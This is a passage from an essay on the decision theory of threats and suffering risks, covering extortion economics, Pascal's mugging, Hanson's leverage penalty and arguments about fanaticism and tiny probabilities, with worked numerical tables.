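The average rate and average severity are the same in both rows, but the expected harm differs by a factor of 999.

### How fast the rate would have to fall

Suppose we sort threats into classes, each ten times as harmful as the one before. Each class adds to expected harm in proportion to its harm multiplied by the probability that someone makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener goes ahead. If that probability falls tenfold from one class to the next, every class adds the same amount. Larger threats add less if it falls more than tenfold, and more if it falls less than tenfold.

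| How the probability falls | Harm added at size 1 | At size 1,000 | At size 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1/√*S* | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| As 1/*S* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As 1/*S*² | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

This is the same boundary as a Pareto index of 1 in the discussion of fat tails. A sceptic therefore has to show that a threat a million times larger is more than a million times less likely to be carried out, not just that it is less likely.

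### What a larger threat costs

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann writes (*a*₁, *a*₂) for what the threatener and the target have if the target yields, (*b*₁, *b*₂) for what they have if nothing happens, and (*c*₁, *c*₂) for what they have after an execution. His three rules of thumb then become conditions on three ratios. (His *r*₁ and *r*₂ have nothing to do with the execution rate *r*.)

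| Ratio | Formula | Alice's button | Extortion works well only if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁, the threatener's possible gain against its possible loss | (*a*₁ − *b*₁)/(*b*₁ − *c*₁) | 2 | above 1 |
| *r*₂, the target's cost of yielding against its further loss from an execution | (*b*₂ − *a*₂)/(*a*₂ − *c*₂) | 0.11 | below 1 |
| Threat ratio, the harm to the target against the cost to the threatener | (*b*₂ − *c*₂)/(*b*₁ − *c*₁) | 20 | above 1 |

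Baumann also considers what happens if the threatener can choose the size of the threat. Suppose Bob is much richer than before, and Alice can destroy any amount of his money by spending a twentieth of that amount herself. She still wants $1,000.

| Size of threat | Cost to Alice | *r*₁ | *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $75 | 13 | 2 |
| $10,000 | $500 | 2 | 0.11 |
| $40,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

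The smallest threat is too weak, because Bob would lose only $500 more if it were carried out than if he paid. The largest would cost Alice twice what she could gain. All three conditions hold only between $2,000 and $20,000, which fits Baumann's remark that a threatener wouldn't necessarily choose an arbitrarily big threat.

Alice might still threaten more than $20,000 of harm if she were confident that Bob would pay. Once she has committed herself, a threat pays on average if the chance that he yields is above 1/(1 + *r*₁). For a threat of $1 million, which would cost her $50,000 to carry out, the chance that he refuses must be below about 2%. If a threat pays on average, her expected cost can't exceed the $1,000 she hopes to gain, so the expected harm to Bob can't exceed 20 times that, or $20,000, however large the threat. So if threateners make only threats that pay on average, the chance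 of execution has to fall at least as fast as 1/*S* once threats are very large relative to what they demand.

That limit is the threat ratio multiplied by the demand, and both could be enormous in a cosmic conflict. A party that wants a thousand galaxies has reason to make a much larger threat than one that wants a planet, and if suffering takes few resources to produce, the threat ratio will be high. The limit also assumes that threateners judge correctly how often targets refuse. If one threatener in 1,000 ignores costs and carries out half of its threats whatever their size, it would account for at least 96% of the expected harm from threats of $1 billion for the same $1,000.

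### Why targets yield, and why some don't

A larger threat also gives the target more reason to pay. Suppose Alice's automatic device is real but Bob can't be sure. He pays if his credence that it is real, multiplied by what he would lose, exceeds $1,000. If his credence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, the chance that he refuses a threat of size *S* is 1,000/*S*. The expected harm is then $1,000 at every size.

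Now suppose that one target in 100 refuses on principle, and Alice can't tell which ones they are.

| Size of threat | Expected harm if nobody refuses on principle | If 1% refuse on principle |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,090 |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| $100 million | $1,000 | $1,000,990 |

The chance of refusal can't drop below 1%, so for very large threats the expected harm grows almost in proportion to their size. A threatener who knew about this minimum would stop at about $1.9 million, where the threats are no longer profitable, but one who didn't know might go higher.

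A policy of refusing threats works much better when threateners can recognise it. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that threats are pointless in a population that never gives in and quickly punishes extortionists. The same policy can therefore reduce the number of threats and make each remaining threat more dangerous.

Disbelief, like principle, can make a target more likely to refuse a larger threat. Bob may find a huge threat harder to believe than a modest one, but his doubts don't change whether the device is real. In Sechser's data on military threats, stronger states didn't win compliance more often than weaker ones.

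### Retaliation and cheaper threats

Third parties can lower *r*₁ by punishing extortion, as most societies do by making it a crime, and larger threats may alarm more third parties. The prospect of retaliation can also be a strong deterrent. During the Cold War, a nuclear strike would have hurt either superpower far more than paying some money, but neither could sensibly demand money by threatening a strike, because the other could strike back. Bob's own button in the earlier example also gave him a way to retaliate. It reduced *r*₁ and lowered the threat ratio from 20 to 4.4.

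This protection depends on who is willing to retaliate. Baumann imagines that Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If all ten would punish a threat against any one of them, she has less to gain from each threat and as much to lose as before. If they don't coordinate, she can threaten them one at a time. Threats against beings that most powerful parties ignore would provoke little anger on those beings' behalf. This is one reason Baumann sees value in people condemning all extortion, whatever its target. A party able to threaten harm on a cosmic scale may also be too strong for anyone to punish.

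Threateners may also not need astronomical threats. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post about whether to discuss s-risks openly, argues that ordinary threats take fewer resources and work better. A president would ignore a threat to torture 10^50 simulated beings, whereas one identifiable American victim might affect an election. Even a philosopher who worries about simulated beings has a career and loved ones that could be threatened instead.

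This is a good reason to expect few threats of astronomical suffering against people alive today. It is less convincing for a target such as an AI system with no family or career, whose designers built it to care about all sentient beings. A threat to create suffering minds might be the most effective one against such a target.

### Commitments and rival threateners

Carrying out a threat would leave Alice worse off, but this deters her only until she has set up a device that carries it out automatically. Reliable devices take effort to build, and threateners may build them only when a great deal is at stake. If so, they would carry out large threats more reliably than small ones.

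Baumann mentions that a threatener can also show commitment by carrying out part of the threat in advance, which causes some of the harm even if the target then gives in. This isn't possible for every threat. A threatener that could act only in the distant future, long after the conflict was over, would find it hard to show that it meant to carry out the threat.

Competition between threateners could make threats both larger and more likely to be carried out. Suppose Alice, Carol and Dan each demand $6,000 from Bob, who has $10,000, and each has an automatic device. Bob can pay only one of them, so at least two devices go off. He will probably pay whoever threatens the worst harm, so each has a reason to threaten something worse than the others do. Baumann calls this a "threat auction". He tentatively doubts that such auctions would work well, because a target facing many demands has more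 reason to refuse them all. But this would deter the threateners only if they realised it before committing themselves.

These mechanisms don't settle how the probability that a threat is carried out changes with its size, *S*. If threateners weigh costs and understand their targets, that probability would probably fall at least as fast as 1/*S* for any given demand. A threat far more likely to be carried out than this limit allows would have to come from someone who had misjudged the target, committed too early or stopped caring about the cost.

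### When the speaker picks the number

In a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Unlike Alice, who had to pay for a bigger threat, the stranger only has to say a bigger number.

The arrows stand for repeated operations. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

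Yudkowsky was worried about a standard way of assigning probabilities, which halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit of information needed to specify it. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. Because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, the stranger can raise the stakes enormously while making the story only slightly more complex. The probability then falls far more slowly than 1/*S*, so someone who maximises expected value will care more about the stranger's claim than about anything else.

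Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and makes promises instead. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with ten times the contents of his wallet. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal replies that this is much less likely, since the mugger probably doesn't have the money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can supply any amount. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, which gives an expected 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

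In *Counting on numbers*, the philosopher Peter Baumann (2009) compares Pascal's mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Nobody should agree to go first, but Pascal does when he states a probability before hearing the mugger's final offer. Baumann proposes that Pascal's credence should fall as the promised amount rises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so Pascal's credence should depend on how likely the magic is to exist.

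Real threateners fall between these two cases. Control of a galaxy's resources, like magic, would make threats of many sizes possible, so good evidence of that control makes both large and small threats more credible. But those resources are limited, and the target may be able to check what they are.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that credence should fall faster than the stakes rise. He would be slightly less worried by a threat to kill ten people than by a threat to kill one, about ten times less worried by a threat to kill 1,000, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. If his worry reflects his credence, the expected number of deaths still rises a hundredfold between one victim and 1,000, so his credence falls faster than the stakes rise only somewhere above 1,000. Yudkowsky replied that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite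 the atmosphere, and couldn't assume this was improbable just because it would kill so many people. He is right about physics, but the person making a threat chooses its size, and a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) proposes that Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if refusing might bring him many other, equally vast rewards. Yudkowsky doubts that such possibilities would cancel exactly, and with numbers this large, even the slightest imbalance would determine which choice has the higher expected value. For real threats, the imbalance may be substantial, because someone who threatens harm unless you pay is presumably more likely to harm you if you don't.

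A mugger can also use a number he didn't make up. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will wipe out humanity unless he buys a pint of beer, because the brewery needs £2 to keep the power on at its vaccine plant. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the combined probability is one in a quadrillion. Published estimates suggest that ten quadrillion people could still be born, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The scale of cosmic threats also comes from estimates of what the future could contain, so a sceptic can't dismiss them merely because Yudkowsky's mugger made up his number.

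### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different answer in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Perhaps vast numbers of people could be hurt, but a random person's claim that they could do it should tell us very little about whether it will happen. Yudkowsky worked out a reason. If *N* people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's fate, so a person chosen at random has at most about a 1 in *N* chance of being the one on whom *N* others depend.

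In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It puts the mugging exactly on the 1/*S* boundary, because a larger number multiplies the stakes and divides the probability by the same factor. The expected number of lives at stake therefore depends on the evidence, not on the number the mugger names. Seeing him tear open the sky, which is at least a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth, would raise the expected number to at least a billion. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also argues for a linear prior probability, which limits how much a mugger can extract. On the boundary, however, the sum over ever-larger possibilities still does not converge, so Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity.

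Yudkowsky mainly worries that the penalty can prevent someone from accepting a claim, however strong the evidence. If the mugger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives, no evidence that a human brain could take in would make the claim probable, even if the sky opened in flames. The penalty would also forbid a physicist from accepting a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that we could have that many descendants. Yudkowsky partly defends the penalty by arguing that a person who applies it still acts sensibly, since they would pay the five dollars once the sky opened. He remains uneasy about someone who pays while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he knows of no better rule.

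The penalty is much easier to overcome at the scale of the reachable universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth so far. The penalty is then about 10^−68, which 226 bits of evidence would offset. A person takes in far more than that by looking around a room. He would also give less than a 1 in 10^18 chance that a stranger has magic powers, which is enough to defeat Bostrom's mugger. So the penalty rules out threats that involve absurdly large numbers, but not threats from a civilisation whose resources everyone can see.

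Another commenter found a gap in the reasoning by having the mugger threaten an even larger number of factory-farmed pigs. The penalty works because you were far more likely to be one of the *N* people than the person deciding their fate. If you couldn't have been a pig, you can't doubt the threat on these grounds, however many pigs it involves. Hanson's answer therefore works only if you could have been any of the beings that count morally. Otherwise, it would not cover threats against animals or unfamiliar artificial minds.

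The penalty is also about whether *you* are the person who can prevent the harm. Even if only one person in *N* is ever in that position, someone may be in it and refuse a threat, and the threatener may then carry it out. An outsider estimating total future suffering can't use the penalty to rule out such a case.

### Rewarding large threats

There is a strategic reason to refuse the mugger even if he might be telling the truth. Suppose Bob pays whenever his expected loss from refusing is greater than the demand, and his credence that Alice will act stays at 10%. She can get up to $1,000 by threatening to destroy $10,000, and up to $10,000 by threatening to destroy $100,000. If larger threats are no harder for her to make, he has given her a reason to make them as large as possible, and anyone else who learns how he responds can exploit him the same way. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's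 post raised this problem.

Bob could instead fix the most he will ever pay, or refuse all such demands. Samin's policy of yielding at random would also help, because the chance of yielding depends on what the threatener stands to gain and doesn't rise with the size of the threat. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities when planning for future muggings.

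We can't infer how much suffering to expect from a good reason not to give in to a threat. Suppose every threatener has a device that automatically carries out the threat if the target refuses.

| Target's policy | Threats | Refusals | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually pays | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Never pays, and threateners know it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Never pays, but threateners don't know or don't care | 100 | 100 | 100 |

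Refusal works well in the second row and disastrously in the third, but in both rows every threat is carried out. A target could therefore be right to adopt a policy of refusal and still expect terrible harm from any threat it receives. The number of executions also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. If the target that usually pays responds to bigger threats with bigger payments, the five threats carried out against it may be far worse than two modest ones.

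The distinction also matters for people who aren't being threatened. A donor who funds research into preventing extortion gives nothing to a threatener, so the strategic case against paying muggers is not a reason to withhold funding.

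## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous suffering should decide

If powerful parties will almost never carry out large threats, a donor who pays to prevent them will almost certainly achieve nothing. The same money could spare some people or animals a harm that is sure to happen. A donor who compares the two options by expected disvalue may still have to choose preventing the threats, a choice many philosophers consider fanatical.

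Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, distinguishes positive and negative fanaticism. Positive fanaticism holds that for any finite good and any probability above zero, some other finite good is so large that getting it with that probability is better than having the first for sure. Negative fanaticism holds that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss is so bad that accepting the first for sure is better than facing the second with that probability. It implies that some threat would be so bad if executed that even a one in 10^20 chance of it is worse than the certainty of a thousand people in agony.

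Small chances of serious harm often justify a sacrifice. In Russell's example, a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday because she might give her grandfather COVID-19, although she probably just has an allergy. Negative fanaticism goes further because it sets no lower limit on the probability. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. In a version about suffering, we could abandon a thousand people to certain agony to remove a one in 10^18 chance that 10^27 people will suffer the same way. The expected number of victims from that chance is a billion, so anyone who decides by expected disvalue must abandon the thousand.

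The argument about threats needs only a weaker claim, that one particular probability of one particular amount of suffering should get its full weight. Its defenders would be unwise to rely on more. Barrett points out that, given a few widely accepted assumptions, fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any finite good. The same reasoning applies to infinitely bad outcomes. A fanatic who gave an eternal hell one chance in 10^30 would have to prioritize avoiding it over avoiding any finite threat, so executed threats would no longer dominate.

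### Which probabilities are tiny

People often call a bet on a remote chance of something enormous "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal salvation makes belief in God worthwhile. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, thinks they use the label too freely. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that an engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for them before each take-off. Astronomers track asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance that one hits in a given century is between one in a million and one in ten million. Most people consider these precautions prudent. Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as Pascalian, though a risk of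 one in ten billion might qualify.

We can sort some illustrative values of *p*, the probability that someone carries out large threats, in the same way:

| *p* | How people treat other risks of this size | Does the charge of fanaticism apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | They take precautions as a matter of course | No |
| One in a million | Airlines and engineers work hard to reduce them | Not by Lewis's test |
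| One in 10^20 | Nobody prepares for them | Yes |

In the earlier worked example, threats matched incidental suffering at a *p* of one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, depending on how much worse a unit of threatened suffering was. Neither probability is Pascalian by Lewis's test. For threats to break even at one in 10^20, threatened suffering would have to be 10^20 times worse than incidental suffering per unit of resources. Someone who defends the argument at those odds must assume that ratio and also tolerate fanatical choices.

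Lewis's examples give the argument only limited support, though. Airlines know how often engines fail from records of millions of flights, whereas a *p* of one in a million would be a guess. The stakes in the examples are also modest. People clearly act on remote risks, but we can't infer from a pilot's routine whether a remote risk should outweigh nearly everything else.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* makes a similar case for s-risks as a whole. It argues that any cut-off for ignoring a probability, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, is somewhat arbitrary, and that it would be unreasonable to consider an s-risk unlikely enough to neglect. Astronomical suffering could arise in many independent ways. Even if digital minds were impossible, for instance, animal farming on a cosmic scale could still be possible. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused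 mass suffering before, and new technology and larger populations could increase it.

This is a good reason not to ignore s-risks, but a much weaker reason not to ignore threats. If the probability of incidental suffering is 10% and that of executed threats is one in a billion, s-risks as a category pass any sensible probability threshold because of the incidental suffering.

Even a large *p* doesn't settle the matter for an individual donor. Suppose *p* is 1%, and a $100 million research programme would cut it to 0.9%. A $100 donation pays for a millionth of the programme, so we might credit it with lowering *p* by one in a billion. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that most real choices are like this. A voter, for instance, slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning from some middling level. People who object to acting on tiny probabilities will presumably also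 object to acting on tiny changes in larger ones. Lewis would assess the programme as a whole. Similarly, nobody thinks an engineer foolish for doing a careful inspection that hardly changes the chance that a building collapses.

### A chain of small steps

Fanaticism follows from assumptions that seem plausible, even though it seems wrong itself. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas developed the best-known argument of this kind. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, by Petra Kosonen, retells their story of a devil who visits you in the last year of your life. He offers you ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and immediate death otherwise. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower. After some 50,000 such trades, each of which seemed worth accepting, your chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21.

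The same reasoning applies to suffering, except that each step makes things worse. Ten victims with a probability of 99% would surely be worse than one victim for certain, and a hundred victims with a probability of 98% would be worse again. Each further step cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of victims by ten.

| Step | Probability | Victims if it happens |
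|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98% | 100 |
| 100 | 37% | 10^100 |
| 1,000 | One in 23,000 | 10^1,000 |
| 4,582 | One in 10^20 | 10^4,582 |

If every step is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first. One victim for certain is then better than a one in 10^20 chance of 10^4,582 victims. We could start from a larger sure loss or continue for longer, so the same reasoning leads to negative fanaticism, the view that for any sure loss and any probability above zero, a large enough loss at that probability is worse.

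The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that a large enough increase in suffering can make up for any slight fall in its probability. The second is transitivity: if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Few philosophers want to give up transitivity. But anyone who gives up the first assumption must say that at some point in the chain, a tiny cut in the probability matters so much that no increase in suffering could make up for it. Russell thinks that to be consistent we must accept either this or fanaticism, and that both are implausible.

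Barrett answers that the chain resembles the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. If the line between negligible and serious probabilities is vague in the same way, no single step will seem to cross it, even though the chain ends clearly on the other side. This reply works as well for suffering as for happy lives, but it gives little guidance about threats because the plausible values of *p* may well lie in the vague region.

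The chain also soon requires more victims than the universe could contain. Suppose the largest possible threat could harm 10^50 victims. The number of steps we can take before reaching that limit depends on how many extra victims we require at each step.

| Increase in victims for each 1% cut in probability | Steps to reach 10^50 victims | Probability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 50 | 60% |
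| Twofold | 166 | 19% |
| 10% | 1,208 | One in 190,000 |
| 2% | 5,814 | One in 2 × 10^25 |

Almost everyone would agree that ten times as many victims make up for a 1% cut in probability. But if the universe is finite, the number of victims can't keep growing tenfold, and it reaches its limit while the probability is still 60%. To reach really small probabilities, we have to accept that a 10% or even a 2% increase in victims makes up for the same cut. Expected disvalue supports this, but fewer people's intuitions do, and this step-by-step argument was meant to persuade people who distrust expected values. In that case, it helps the defender of the threats argument less than it first seems to.

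### Suffering in distant galaxies

Hayden Wilkinson has given further arguments for fanaticism, about parts of the universe we can't affect. Barrett illustrates one with small numbers, and we can adapt the example to suffering. Suppose we must allow either one certain victim or a threat with a 20% chance of 1,000 victims. In a distant galaxy, there will be between zero and four victims whatever we do. The five cases below are equally likely.

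| Number of victims | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Certain harm + distant galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Threat + distant galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In each of the last two rows, totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 victims each have a 20% chance. The remaining total is 5 if we allow the certain harm and 1,000 if we allow the threat. The threat is therefore worse by stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is worse than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of badness and more likely to reach some. Separability is the idea that suffering we can't affect should make no difference to our choice. If it holds, the threat must also be worse when we leave the distant galaxy out.

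The same construction works for much smaller probabilities. With a million equally likely cases, a one in a million chance of 1,000,001 victims comes out worse than one victim for certain. We get the same ranking as expected disvalue gives, without assuming that expected disvalue is the right measure.

Another of Wilkinson's arguments raises a difficulty for the reply that distant suffering does matter to our choices. If our uncertainty about suffering in the distant galaxy is wide enough, and is independent of whether the threat succeeds, a person who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance may want to avoid the threat while they don't know how much suffering there is far away. Yet they know that learning the exact amount would change their mind, whatever it was.

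Russell shows that separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other, which weakens these otherwise very strong arguments. Imagine a harsh lottery that produces 2 victims with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. A mild lottery has the same probabilities but always one victim fewer: 1, 3, 7 and so on. Two harsh lotteries in separate galaxies should be worse than two mild ones. But suppose both harsh lotteries depend on the same coin flips, and the mild lotteries depend on those flips and one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, the first mild lottery produces 1 victim and the second produces one fewer than twice as many victims as each harsh lottery. If it lands tails, the two mild lotteries swap results. Either way, the mild lotteries together produce exactly as many victims as the harsh ones.

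Fanatics can avoid the contradiction by applying separability only where the number of possible outcomes is finite. Russell and Barrett object that this restriction looks arbitrary, because distant suffering seems irrelevant for the same reason in finite and infinite cases. The objection is fair, but real threateners have limited resources, so the restricted principle may be enough for the argument about threats. Barrett answers that we can't rule out lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes in distant galaxies, and even a slight chance of one makes the restricted principle inapplicable.

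### Limits on disvalue

People who reject fanaticism can say there is a limit to how bad things can get, as on some of the bounded views discussed earlier. On the earlier scale *x*/(1 + *x*), with *x* in trillions of victims, the first trillion victims add 0.5 to the total badness. If a thousand trillion are already suffering, another trillion add only about 0.000001, which is about 500,000 times less. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a limit implausible.

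Barrett notes that philosophers disagree about whether each further happy life is worth as much as the last, but that it is less controversial that each further life of suffering is just as bad as the last. A limit on total value therefore fits suffering less well than happiness. We could instead say that all victims matter equally but that further victims should influence our choices less and less, though this would lead to the same choices as limiting the value itself.

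A more serious problem is that a limit on how bad an outcome can be reduces the importance of large harms at every probability. Barrett's case about happy lives can be adapted to show this. Suppose the world almost certainly contains so many victims that it is close to the limit, but there is a one in 10^18 chance that it contains only one. One policy adds 10^60 victims in the first situation, and another adds a single victim in the second. With a suitable limit, the first policy is less bad, although it will almost certainly add 10^60 victims while the other will almost certainly add none. On this view, people who believe that animals already suffer on countless planets would have little reason to prevent a threat from being carried out, even if that were 90% likely to happen.

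A limit on disvalue may not even stop tiny changes in probability from deciding what we should do. Tarsney makes this point about very good futures, and it holds for terrible ones too. Suppose the limit is 1, a terrible future with disvalue close to 1 is already 99% likely, and the alternative is a good future with no suffering. A further harm that is sure to happen would add 0.001 to the disvalue of the good future but practically nothing to that of the terrible one, so its expected disvalue is about 0.00001. Raising the probability of the terrible future by one in 50,000 has an expected disvalue of about 0.00002. We should therefore accept the certain harm to avoid that small increase in probability.

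### Ignoring small probabilities

The other common proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Barrett lists several suggested thresholds, including one in 10,000 from the Comte de Buffon in 1777, one in 144,768 from the Marquis de Condorcet a few years later, and one in two quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton. A *p* of one in a million would be treated as zero under either eighteenth-century threshold but would count in full under Monton's.

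Even with an agreed threshold, the result depends on how we group events. Suppose someone ignores anything less likely than one in a million. Suppose also that powerful parties will meet a million times, and that each encounter has a one in 100 million chance of ending in an executed threat. Each encounter alone falls below the threshold, but if the encounters are independent, the chance that at least one ends in an executed threat is about 1%.

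Lewis gives the example of crossing a British road without looking, which on a rough estimate carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and over 80 years of daily crossings would run about a 20% risk of serious injury. Lewis concludes that a risk deserves attention if it reaches the threshold under at least one reasonable way of grouping events. This helps the defender of the threats argument if encounters are fairly independent. If they would all have the same outcome, the million encounters amount to a single event with a probability of one in 100 million, and no grouping brings it above the threshold.

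A more careful version, called tail discounting, avoids the problem. We rank outcomes from best to worst, drop the outcomes at each end up to the threshold probability, and calculate expected disvalue from the rest. The result then doesn't depend on how we divide up the encounters.

Tail discounting has a peculiar result for threats, though. It ignores rare threats when they would be much worse than everything else, as they would have to be in order to dominate. Suppose executed threats have a probability of one in a billion and the threshold is one in a million. If executed threats would be far worse than anything else that could happen, they belong to the extreme that we leave out. If incidental suffering could be just as bad and has a probability of 10%, the probability of outcomes that bad is well above the threshold, and the threats count in full.

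Tail discounting can also lead people to turn down protection that they know they will want. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that two hostile powers ever meet, and a one in 10,000 chance that an executed threat follows if they do. A safeguard that would prevent this costs its owner $1 million if the powers meet and pays $1 if they don't. The overall chance of an executed threat is one in 10 million, so someone who ignores risks below one in a million rejects the safeguard. Yet they would want it if they learned that the powers would meet, because the risk would then be one in 10,000, and they would also want it if they learned that the powers would never meet, because they would receive the dollar.

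Barrett admits that this kind of inconsistency can cost people money but argues that fanatics do worse. A fanatic thinks the harsh lottery described above is worse than any result it could produce, because its expected number of victims is infinite. Suppose she faces that lottery, and a separate lottery has the same probabilities but one more victim in each outcome. Once the second lottery has run, she will pay $100 to swap her own lottery for its result, whatever that result is. Beforehand, she prefers her own lottery, so she will pay $50 to prevent the later swap. She could have kept her lottery for free by refusing both offers. The puzzle requires that the number of victims have no upper limit, so it is less of a problem for someone who defends only the claim about threats in a finite universe.

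Barrett is most attracted to another version, which ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. It would ignore a $100 donation that lowers *p* from 1% by one in a billion, even though 1% is far above any threshold. This fits the common feeling that a donation isn't worth making if it will almost certainly change nothing. But the grouping problem returns, this time across donors. If a million donors each reason this way, nobody funds the $100 million programme that would have cut *p* to 0.9%.

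### Tarsney's circle

Tarsney goes further and argues that anyone who never lets tiny changes in probability decide will end up with circular preferences. Suppose a woman would always rather spare one person from certain suffering than avoid a one in a million chance of suffering of any size. A million people are about to suffer. She accepts a trade that spares one of them for certain but adds 1,000,001 victims in one of a million equally likely cases. She then accepts a second trade, which spares another person and adds the new victims in a different case, and continues until she has made a million trades.

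By then, every case has lost a million victims and gained 1,000,001, so she ends up with one more victim than she started with, whichever case is real. She preferred each position to the one before it, but she prefers the first to the last.

Tarsney's general proof for losses uses very weak assumptions: preferences shouldn't be circular, a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and any outcome could be worse. The version for gains assumes instead that any outcome could be better. Some extreme suffering-focused views deny this, because they treat a world without suffering as the best possible. They have no similar reason to deny that things could be worse, so the argument applies more widely to suffering than to gains.

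With a threshold of one in 10^15, completing the circle takes at least 10^15 trades, and nobody will ever make that many. Tarsney still regards circular preferences as a very serious drawback. The circle resembles a familiar objection to ignoring small risks, that a society that accepts each of them in turn can make a catastrophe almost inevitable.

We can reject this general form of anti-fanaticism without accepting fanaticism. Tarsney favours a permissive middle position, which allows a rational person to have no settled preference between the sure thing and the long shot. She can choose either, as long as she treats her past choices as preferences that limit her later ones. In the example, she may accept 999,999 trades but must refuse the last, which would leave her worse off than at the start. Tarsney grants that this behaviour might be unreasonable but doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

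If this is right, two donors who agree about every probability and every amount of suffering could still fund different projects when the chance of success is tiny. Threats might account for most expected suffering without anyone being obliged to put them first. This freedom matters much less when the probabilities are larger. For example, a government that cut *p* from 1% to 0.5% would substantially reduce a serious risk.

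Kosonen describes a related view on which rationality requires only that people respect stochastic dominance. We are very unsure how much suffering the rest of the universe contains, and with enough uncertainty, an option with higher expected value often stochastically dominates the alternatives, much as in the table with the distant galaxy. This happens less readily when the expected value comes from a tiny probability of something enormous, so on this view too, people would have more freedom to ignore a *p* of one in 10^20 than a *p* of 1%.

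### Rescuing the many or the few

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends fanaticism only for rescues, where someone can save either a few people for certain or many with a small probability. Suppose a volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. The only rescue boat is certain to reach the small island but has a one in three chance of reaching the large one.

Now suppose nobody knows who is on which island. Heading for the small island gives each of the five people a 3 in 15 chance of rescue, while heading for the large one gives each a 4 in 15 chance, which is better for everybody. It shouldn't matter morally who is where, so heading for the large island is also better when we know. The same reasoning applies at any probability if the large island has enough people.

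The argument carries over to suffering if everyone would suffer equally badly. Suppose that one person in a group of 2,000,001 will certainly suffer, and that a threat has a one in a million chance of being carried out, which would make all the others suffer. If nobody knows who the certain victim is, each person has a 1 in 2,000,001 chance of being that victim and twice that chance of suffering because of the threat. If we can prevent only one of the two harms, everyone has reason to want us to prevent the threatened one. Even people who normally ignore tiny probabilities can accept this, because each person is choosing the smaller of two tiny risks of the same harm.

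Kowalczyk's argument also works for people who give a range of probabilities, provided the range doesn't extend down to zero. If *p* could be anywhere from one in a billion to 1%, a threat with more than a billion times as many victims as the certain harm is worse at every point in the range.

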